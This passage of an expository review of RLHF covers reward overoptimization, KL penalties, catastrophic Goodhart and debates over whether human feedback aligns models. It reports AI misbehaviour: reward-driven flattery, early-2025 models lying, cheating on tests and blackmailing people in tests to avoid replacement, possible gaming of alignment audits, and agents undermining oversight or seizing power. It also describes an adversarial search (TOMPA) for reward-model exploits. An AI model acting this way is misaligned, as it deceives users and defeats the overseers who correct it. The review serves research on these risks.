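The formula for π* describes the best policy, but training may not find it. One way to check is to use a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. With this reward, π* raises the probability of a correct answer on every problem the base model could ever solve, so no problem should become harder.

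Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. As they trained a model on mathematics, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% but pass@256 fell. The model must have become less likely to solve some problems, which reweighting by reward cannot explain. These runs had no KL penalty, so in theory the policy should have become nearly certain to solve every training problem that the base model could sometimes solve. On new problems of the same kind, each of six algorithms left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.001) gave a similar pass@1 and a much lower pass@128.

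Real training therefore misses many improvements that the base model makes possible and loses some correct answers that the base model used to find. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar departure, called mode collapse, in which a policy settles on one way of earning a high reward and stops producing others that are equally good. They attribute it to the training loss, which penalizes a model for saying things that raters reject but not for leaving out things that they would accept. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory does not explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

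Training can only reinforce answers the policy generates, so a policy that falls short of the optimum might also miss exploits. That would help the defenders' case, but it protects mainly against very rare exploits. In the business plan example, 1,000 prompts with 32 samples each would produce about 32 flattering answers even before the policy changed. Each would score far above its group's average, so training would start reinforcing flattery almost immediately. An exploit with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly never appear.

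### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

In a trivial sense, all training is reweighting, because a language model gives every possible response some probability above zero. If a correct proof has a base probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, and every other response has a reward of 0, then at β = 0.05 the optimal policy produces the proof 99.8% of the time. Training could amplify an equally rare exploit just as much, so calling the change reweighting is no reassurance. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore ask the more practical question of whether a model solves a problem at least once in a fixed number of attempts.

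By this measure, most of the gains come from problems that the base model could already solve. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their trained versions when both get tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, since 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that a base model solved had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested a small model after unusually long reinforcement learning and found that it could solve 48 new problems but could no longer solve 175 others, while 2,388 remained solvable. On a hard graph-coloring task, another version of the model succeeded on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its base model, but both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts at each.

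Later studies mostly support this view. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their base models on physics and mathematics. The released models had improved mainly by finishing within the token limit and by being right more reliably when they finished. They rarely solved a problem that their base models had failed in all eight attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that one small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that training mostly reorders candidate tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

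If training only sharpened the base model's preferences, a developer could get the same gains by sampling differently. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) tried this by raising the base model's probabilities to a power, which favors responses that were already likely, and reported results on par with reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) repeated the method on three base models and gained only 2 to 4 points on a standard mathematics benchmark, roughly 8 to 12 points less than reinforcement learning. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that the method beats ordinary low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suits the task, which may explain the difference. The reward evidently supplies information that the base model's probabilities lack.

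In some cases, training also clearly goes beyond what the base model could do. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on problems that the base model could almost never solve completely, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved them within 16 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can do this by making each step of a solution more reliable. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, but at 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time. The full solution would look new to anyone who had sampled the base model a few hundred times, even though each step was familiar.

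Training still requires the model to succeed some of the time. In experiments with small models, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) found that a model that performed each skill reliably could still fail to learn to combine them if it never produced a complete solution during training. Adding a modest number of worked examples of the combined skills fixed this. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the same pattern, though it notes that an earlier study had succeeded without such examples. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), training extends what a model can do when pretraining has left room for improvement and the problems are difficult but not out of reach.

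Most of this evidence comes from fairly small models and automatically checked answers, so applying it to human feedback is partly guesswork. But the same conditions should apply to exploits. Training will amplify an exploit that the base model sometimes produces, and it has nothing to reinforce if neither the exploit nor anything leading toward it ever appears. Human feedback may make the intermediate cases easier to learn than a pass-or-fail checker does. A slightly more flattering answer can earn a slightly higher score, so a policy could reach extreme flattery through small, rewarded steps. "It only reweights" is therefore a fair description of many training runs, but it does not limit how much a future run can change a model's behavior.

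### What conditioning on approval selects

Suppose training worked exactly as Korbak and colleagues describe, with rater approval as the condition. Suppose also that of every 100 answers from a base model, 70 are right, 21 are obviously wrong and 9 are convincingly wrong. Raters approve 99% of the convincingly wrong answers, none of the obviously wrong ones and only 90% of the right ones, perhaps because a right answer sometimes includes an unwelcome caveat. Conditioning on approval keeps 63 right answers and about 9 wrong ones. The share of wrong answers falls from 30% to 12%, but every wrong answer that remains fooled a rater, whereas most of the base model's errors were obvious.

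A smaller β raises the share of wrong answers. If the reward is the logarithm of the approval probability, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, π* multiplies each answer's base probability by its approval probability raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1 this is the calculation above. At β = 0.1 the share is back up to 25%, at 0.05 it is 46%, and at 0.02 it is 94%. The convincing errors had only a 9-point advantage in approval, but the larger exponent magnifies it.

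If raters approved the convincing errors 90% of the time, as often as the right answers, wrong answers would make up 11% of the output at any β. If raters approved those errors 80% of the time, training harder would steadily remove them. The Bayesian account is the same in all three cases, so its implications for safety depend on whether raters slightly prefer the convincing errors or the right answers.

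## The case that human feedback is good enough for current models

Several of the people who built RLHF accept that raters sometimes prefer a convincing error, but still think the method is worth using. They never expected unaided raters to keep up with machines of unlimited ability. They think human feedback works well enough for current models, and that people can find and fix its failures before the failures become dangerous.

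### A basic solution to build on

In 2023, Paul Christiano defended the 2017 experiments with Atari games and simulated robots, on which he was lead author. In his view, the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people, perhaps with AI help, rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train it to take highly rated actions. He acknowledged that consequences are hard to evaluate and that a model might behave well until it gets a chance to do something nobody can undo.

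He still thought researchers had to build the simple version first. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to considered training on expensive human judgments impractical for mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in the deeper problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a way to learn from expensive evaluations.

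Christiano found the arguments that RLHF must fail weaker than their proponents believed. Almost all of them apply only to models above human level, and nobody knows how far above. He called it a completely open empirical question whether models will fake good behavior despite simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments made this plausible but could not justify 90% confidence in it. He also responded to the complaint that RLHF hides problems by training away their symptoms. He said researchers can deliberately train a model with weak overseers and have stronger ones check the results, which would give them realistic examples of misleading behavior to study.

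Most of this argument defends a research program, and it supports relying on RLHF only while people can still judge the model's work. Christiano expected to extend that period with better feedback and with adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. He did not think every improvement to RLHF counted as progress on alignment.

### Useful or sufficient?

In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022), Buck Shlegeris complained that people ask whether RLHF "works" when they mean several different things. One question is whether developers could safely build a very powerful AI using only feedback from unaided humans. He thought this would probably go badly, because raters' mistakes would lead training to select for models that deceive them, and because even perfect feedback would not rule out a model that waits for an opportunity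 to seize power.

Shlegeris thought a good plan would very likely include fine-tuning on the evaluations of some overseer, who may have software and AI assistants. He accepted that such training selects for models that look aligned, which makes any remaining misalignment hard to detect. But he knew of no compelling alternative, since training on a reward signal is "basically all of machine learning". He even thought RLHF might be safer than clever prompting, because developers could use it to get the same performance from a less capable model.

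In the comments on Shlegeris's post, the researcher David Dalrymple argued that filtering a model's outputs would be safer than reinforcement learning. He reasoned that in ordinary text, reasoning that looks sound tends to be sound. Filtering chooses among texts in which this is still true, whereas reinforcement learning can teach a model to produce only the appearance of sound reasoning. Shlegeris replied that the best policy under a KL penalty also just reweights the base model's answers, so he saw no general reason to expect it to give worse results than filtering.

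Lawrence Chan pointed out an exception. In his example, a million normal sentences have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. Picking at random among the sentences scoring above 99 yields the adversarial one about once in 10,000 tries. Under a KL penalty, the adversarial sentence is likelier than all the others combined unless the penalty's coefficient, β, exceeds about 7,200. At that setting, a sentence with a reward of 100 is only 1.4% more likely than one with a reward of 0, so training has almost no useful effect. Capping the reward would fix this, but the example shows that Shlegeris's reply depends on the reward model not hugely overrating any response.

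### When retraining on errors is enough

Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* gives the most precise argument that a flawed model can be acceptable. A situation is low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. New kinds of input may then cause mistakes for a while, but developers train on those mistakes and the system adapts, so they don't have to anticipate every exploit.

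The argument can be stated mathematically. Suppose an AI makes T decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the total value people can expect if the AI outputs y at step t and behaves ideally at every later step. Let ρ be the most that any single output can change this value, and let k be the delay, in decisions, before the AI has been retrained on a given decision.

Start with an AI that always behaves ideally, and replace its decisions with the real AI's decisions one at a time, from first to last. Each replacement costs Uₜ(ideal output) − Uₜ(actual output). The value left after one replacement is the value from which the next one starts, so these costs add up exactly to the real AI's total shortfall. Training therefore only has to reduce the cost of individual decisions, on inputs that actually occur. For a well-behaved class of problems (those with convex losses), a standard result about learning from a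 stream of data limits the total shortfall to a constant times

ρ · k · √T

The limit on the average shortfall per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and a constant of 1, the limit is 1 per decision after 10,000 decisions, which guarantees nothing because no decision can lose more than 1. The limit falls to 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million. But if one decision could destroy a billion units of value, the limit after 100 million decisions would be 10 million units per decision, which is too high to be useful.

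No one has proved the result for neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold relative to the best model that training can find, and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this.

The argument depends on the low-stakes assumption, because retraining can repair only damage that is small and reversible. It also assumes a perfect objective, meaning that someone can score each output by its real value. RLHF doesn't provide such an objective, so retraining would not remove errors that raters keep approving, such as the leap-year bug. Christiano set up the low-stakes case to separate finding a good objective from preventing catastrophes. He warned that low stakes don't guarantee safety, since a situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand.

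Christiano no longer expects the stakes to stay low for long. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that developers train agents to maximize reward, which could motivate them to undermine human control and hide the evidence. Two months later, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk for the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. His old argument still covers a chatbot that gives mediocre business advice, but not an agent that could interfere with its own retraining.

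### What simple fixes achieved in 2025

Jan Leike, who worked with Christiano on the 2017 paper and now works on alignment at Anthropic, draws on his experience to make this case in *Alignment is not solved*. Early in 2025, models trained with heavy reinforcement learning were lying and cheating on tests often enough that he wrote a worried internal memo, which he says "didn't age well".

His main evidence comes from automated auditing. An AI agent puts the model being tested in a tempting scenario, such as an imminent shutdown it can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get it to misbehave. A second model judges the transcript. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from May, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Models from OpenAI and Google improved around the same time.

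Leike was most impressed by how little the fixes required. In tests, most models of early 2025 would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Anthropic responded with some example answers, some reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model, and from Sonnet 4.5 onward the measured rate of such behavior was essentially zero. Defenders expect developers to repair models this way, by finding a failure, training against it and checking that it is gone.

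This check depends on how good the auditor is. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks. Leike's team considered part of this problem. They removed a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 more likely to notice when it was being tested. The final model noticed less often and also misbehaved less, whereas one would expect it to misbehave more if it had behaved well only because it recognized the tests. This is decent evidence, though for only one model. But Anthropic also uses the audit scores to choose its fixes, which selects for models that score well on the audit, though much more weakly than training directly on a reward does.

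Leike describes all this as alignment "on easy mode" because people could still read and understand what the models did. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. Instead of aligning superintelligence directly, he hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. One reader replied that copies of a single model would make the same errors of judgment, so they would lack the independent criticism that corrects mistakes in human science.

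### Is alignment the default?

Some defenders make much stronger claims than Leike. In a dispute that ran through 2025 and 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave about a 70% chance that, if people build AIs capable of seizing power, the large majority will be aligned with humanity "because of RLHF" and pose no existential threat. The claim still allows for considerable lesser harm, including damage to the world economy.

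Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, answered that RLHF trains models to satisfy people immediately, while alignment requires principles. He thought Claude was the best behaved current model, and said its training appeared to use less human feedback than that of other models and more AI feedback based on a written constitution. A reader objected that the original claim used "RLHF" to mean the whole family of current training methods, and that no leading company still used the older method alone. Harms accepted that his reply had been too narrow, though another reader thought the original essay used the term inconsistently.

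Reading "RLHF" broadly, to include AI judges, rubrics and automatic checkers, makes the forecast more relevant to how companies train models, but it also means defenders have more to show. Evidence about human raters covers only part of the broader claim. The critics' argument from evaluator error applies to all these forms of feedback, so broadening the term doesn't answer it.

The two sides also disagreed about how good an AI has to be. The same reader argued that a model doesn't need to solve moral philosophy, only to behave at least as well as the person it replaces and to avoid mistakes nobody can recover from. Harms wanted a higher standard because an AI may get far more power to change the world than most people have. Other defenders point out that today's models behave more like people than like the ruthless optimizers that pessimists once predicted. They expect training on long tasks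 to make models pursue goals harder, but not enough to overwhelm the good behavior learned in pretraining.

### Adequate for what?

People who agree about today's models can disagree sharply about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise finds that alignment has improved as models have become more capable, but too slowly to match the rising stakes. In Patel's interview, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

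Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the most detailed public assessment of a current developer, also supports this view, arguing that the company's models pose little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Among other things, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. But it claims that the way Anthropic trained the models, taken alone, makes it only "somewhat unlikely" that they have pervasive misalignment nobody has noticed. The company also raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security professionals.

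Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

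The reason for the low risk matters as much as the rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model must be both able and inclined to cause a catastrophe, and that the two are independent. A 2% chance of the ability and a 50% chance of the inclination give a risk of 1%, as do a 50% chance of the ability and a 2% chance of the inclination. Training has done much to make the model safe only in the second case. In the first, the risk rises as models improve, which may happen soon. In November, with much greater access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

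### The factual questions in dispute

The critics, the defenders who rely on the base model and the defenders who rely on repair make different predictions about six things:

- How far does a KL penalty limit exploitation? Defenders expect a modest penalty to keep rare errors rare, while critics expect some of them to earn enough reward to overcome it.
- What do reward-model ensembles (several reward models scoring the same answer) and fresh comparisons correct? The retraining argument needs them to remove errors faster than training finds new ones. Neither would help much with a mistake that all the reward models and raters share.
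- Does training make models better at misleading people? If it raises the false approval rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters judge correct, then more feedback of the same kind could make matters worse.
- Are the failures seen so far mild and easy to notice? Leike's optimism depends on developers seeing a problem in time to fix it.
- Do models come to aim at the evaluator's approval? A model that did could behave differently when it thought nobody was grading.
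- Can critiques written by other models, better training or more time make raters reliable enough? Christiano and Shlegeris both expected developers to strengthen human judgment as models improved, and neither thought unaided raters would be enough for very powerful systems.

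## How far a KL penalty limits exploitation of the reward model

A KL penalty is useful only if the policy's distance from the base model is a good predictor of how inaccurately the reward model scores the policy's answers. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI were the first to measure this relationship thoroughly, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which found that true quality rose and then fell as optimization continued. Later researchers have tried to explain the fall and find out when a penalty can prevent it.

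### The overoptimization curves

Tracking true quality throughout training would take too many human judgments, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score, and trained smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

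Two simple curves fit the results. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, they are

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b · log d)

The base model's gold score is 0. The constant a reflects the early gains and b reflects how quickly they erode. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to 0 at d = a/b. Since the KL divergence is d², best-of-n loses all its gains at four times the divergence of its peak. The reinforcement learning curve takes longer to return to 0, reaching it at e², or about 7.4, times the divergence of its peak.

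For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone, provided no two responses tie:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If a response outscores a fraction u of what the base model writes, best-of-n makes it n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, because any of the n draws could be this response and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, log n + (n − 1) · log u, over the winning responses. For those responses log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The researchers settled on their best-of-n curve when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they ran the search up to 60,000.

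Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimization and the gold score peaked higher. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. In these experiments, the size of the policy had much less effect on how far it could move before the gold score began to fall. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

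No single KL limit is safe for every method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behavior.

### What the penalty itself did

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its weight, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base model. A larger weight made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping training sooner would. At any given KL divergence, the penalized policies had a higher learned reward but no higher gold score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook,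 Lambert claims the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, but he gives no measurements.

If the penalty works like early stopping, it can still prevent most of the harm, but the developer has to know where to stop. The learned reward keeps rising after true quality has peaked, so the developer needs a separate check on quality to find that point.

The experiment also treated the gold model, which stood in for human raters, as correct by definition. It therefore left out every case in which raters prefer a worse answer, such as the function that ignores leap years. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges this as its main limitation. Lambert describes a related experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against one model and scored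 it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This method can also miss errors that raters make consistently, since both halves would contain them.

### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on comparisons instead of on a reward model's scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, still overoptimize. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset.

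With all three methods, win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Under a weak constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best within the first quarter of the training data, then got worse while their KL divergence kept growing. The reinforcement learning curve from the 2022 study fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, although a quadratic in d fit about equally well. Correcting for summary length did not remove the decline. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to an underdetermined training problem. The comparisons constrain only the relative probabilities of responses in the dataset, so the policy can shift probability to responses that nobody compared.

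IPO overoptimized least, with little or no overoptimization in the largest model. Its loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The smallest models drifted furthest and deteriorated almost immediately. This is compatible with the finding that policy size hardly matters, because in these methods one network serves as both policy and reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger evaluator. GPT-4's judgments are also only a proxy for quality, so the true peak could come earlier or later than the measured one.

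### When a huge reward costs almost no divergence

In the Bayesian account of training, the penalty works because it grows as the policy makes unlikely answers more likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this protection can fail completely. It models the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and proves that the outcome depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows.

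Suppose the reward model overrates one in a million of the initial policy's answers by more than 1,000 points. A new policy that produces such answers once in a thousand adds about 1 point to its average reward, since 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. Making these answers 1,000 times as likely adds 0.001 × log(1,000), or 0.0069 nats, to the KL divergence from the initial policy, and making all the others slightly less likely subtracts 0.0010 nats, for a total of about 0.006 nats. The policy's other answers are the same as before, so its true quality has hardly changed.

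The tail of the error distribution determines whether the policy can do the same with even larger errors and a smaller KL divergence. The table gives the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by at least 1 point in this way, for three error distributions.

| Chance that the error exceeds t | Using errors above 1,000, once in 1,000 answers | Using errors above 1,000,000, once in a million answers |
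|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy-tailed) | 0.006 nats | 0.000013 nats |
| e⁻ᵗ (exponential) | 0.99 nats | 1.0 nats |
| Standard normal | about 500 nats | about 500,000 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed shrinks toward zero as the errors get larger. Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed reward distribution, any target reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy within the limit has an average reward above the target. If true quality is light-tailed, that policy's quality can be no better than the base model's, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also does not apply when the reward is heavy-tailed, because its normalizing constant Z is infinite at any β.

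If the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper bound, the true quality of the best policy rises without limit as β falls to zero. Part of the gain in reward still comes from error, as in the normal model of best-of-n, but a weaker penalty always allows further improvement in true quality.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist within the KL limit, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it probably would if developers held the KL divergence at a fixed level. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme that error is. To raise its reward without increasing the divergence, it can exploit more extreme errors and compensate by doing so less often or by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers. Once most of the reward comes from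 extreme errors, lowering that quality reduces the reward much less.

### Selecting only high-scoring answers

The problem can also arise without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that picks randomly from all answers that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of those answers returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score nearly always comes from a very large error on an ordinary answer. If extreme errors instead become rare fast enough, as they do with a normal distribution, average quality rises without limit.

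For example, suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution. If the error is also standard normal, answers scoring above 10 have an average quality of about 5.1. If the error instead exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t ≥ 1, their average quality is only about 0.2, and raising the threshold to 100 lowers it to about 0.02.

Heavy-tailed error alone, though, never pushes average quality below the base model's. If the error is independent of quality, a better answer is always more likely to pass the threshold, so the selected answers are on average at least as good as the base model's. If optimization makes a model worse than its base, the errors must be larger or more common on bad answers.

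Independence is also the weak point of the reassuring theorems, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. Their counterexample uses only normal distributions. The error is zero for very good and very bad answers, but for middling ones, within one standard deviation of average, it has twice the spread of quality. It averages zero at every level of quality, and yet the highest scores nearly all go to answers near the top of that middling range. However strict the selection, average quality therefore levels off at one standard deviation above the base model's. (Kwa and colleagues state that it returns to the base model's average, but the example doesn't bear that out.)

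### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They treat this as good evidence that the reward models' errors are also light-tailed, because a heavy-tailed error would usually make the total score heavy-tailed.

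Extremely rare outputs are unlikely to appear in a sample, so they also searched for token strings that Starling scored highly. The best one was far too improbable to be worth using. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They could not search every string, so a better search might find larger rewards.

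Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they also describe an attack called TOMPA, which searches directly among tokens and has found more extreme inputs, nonsense strings that reward models score abnormally high. Such strings matter for the theorem only if the base model's probability of writing them isn't correspondingly tiny. For nonsense that probability usually is tiny enough, which is how the prior protects against gibberish.

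Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated tails separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each, and found that the tails varied widely. However, they use "heavy" in a different sense. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1, and call a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. Their other experiments are more relevant to the penalty because they measured true quality, by whether answers to mathematics or multiple-choice questions were correct. They drew up to 1,024 answers per question and selected among them with four reward models. Accuracy typically rose and then fell, both for best-of-n and for a softer version that approximates the best policy under a KL penalty.

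This evidence suggests that overoptimization can occur without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues think the 2022 curves more likely reflect a link between error and quality, where reward models overrate features that make answers worse. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### A penalty that notices rare extremes

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of heavy tails by creating them artificially. They trained a small reward model on human preferences, then raised the absolute value of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10, keeping its sign. At the eighth power, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The transformed model ranks every pair of answers as before, so tests of how often it picks the preferred answer would not detect the change.

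They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against these rewards under a KL penalty and measured quality with a stronger reward model. As the policy moved away from the base model, quality rose and then collapsed, while the learned reward generally kept increasing. Replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence made quality much more stable: it typically rose and then leveled off.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new and old probabilities. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself and then takes the logarithm, so rare, large increases raise it more. In the earlier example, one answer in a thousand has become 1,000 times as likely, which contributes 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 to the average, while the other answers contribute almost exactly 1. The divergence is therefore log 2, or about 0.69 nats, compared with 0.006 for KL. Using errors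 above a million once in a million answers also gives 0.69 nats, so using more extreme errors less often no longer reduces the divergence.

Best-of-n has a similar safeguard built in, because it can never make an answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. Zhang and colleagues show that this limits its reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. Neither safeguard helps with an error that is already common. If the base model flatters users in 10% of its answers, a policy that always flatters them makes those answers only ten times as likely.

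### How much improvement the data can support

In the 2022 study, more comparisons moved the peak higher, but the researchers found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. The improvement in average true quality over the base model is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality across possible responses, K is the KL budget in nats, and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The theoretical model has one large pool of responses, and p is the chance that any given response is a candidate answer to a particular prompt. When p is larger, comparisons collected for one prompt give the developer more information about other prompts.

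The proof combines two limits, one of which comes from the KL budget. The base policy chooses responses independently of their quality, which is normally distributed, so a standard change-of-measure inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this bound, giving σ√(2K).

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the current prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected quality is average. The policy can do no better than choose the best of these 2pM or so responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 · log(1 + 2pM)).

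Suppose p is 0.01. With 300,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to about 4.17σ. Collecting ten times as many raises this ceiling by only 12%, to 4.69σ. The formula also suggests how much KL divergence to allow. With 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling stops rising at 8.7 nats, which corresponds to best-of-n with n around 16,000. Ten times the data justifies allowing only 2.3 more nats.

These bounds limit the gain but don't by themselves predict a decline. If the reward model scored every response at its expected quality given the comparisons, optimizing harder could never reduce average quality in this setup. Quality curves that turn downward therefore come from reward models that fall short of this ideal. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some set of comparisons and some reward model come within a constant factor of the ceiling, so the bound can't be tightened in general by more than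 that factor.

They tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the one in the 2022 study. It labeled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses to real user prompts, and they trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. A linear function of √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak. When they deliberately added noise so that about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, it explained about 95% to 96%.

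The experiment leaves some doubt about the exact formula. For the smallest reward model, log M fit about as well as √(log M), and the two are hard to tell apart because one is almost a linear function of the other between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The data clearly rule out gains proportional to M or √M. The fits test only the effect of M, not how M and K combine, and the researchers reweighted or selected existing responses instead of training policies. They chose the best n using the gold score, which would be expensive for a developer who relies on human raters.

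### Could more data make unlimited optimization safe?

Aouad and colleagues note that their model resembles that of Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, who ask how much a developer would have to specify before an extremely capable agent could safely maximize a fixed reward with no penalty at all. Their answer is a minimum number of bits of information about what people want:

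bits ≥ D / q

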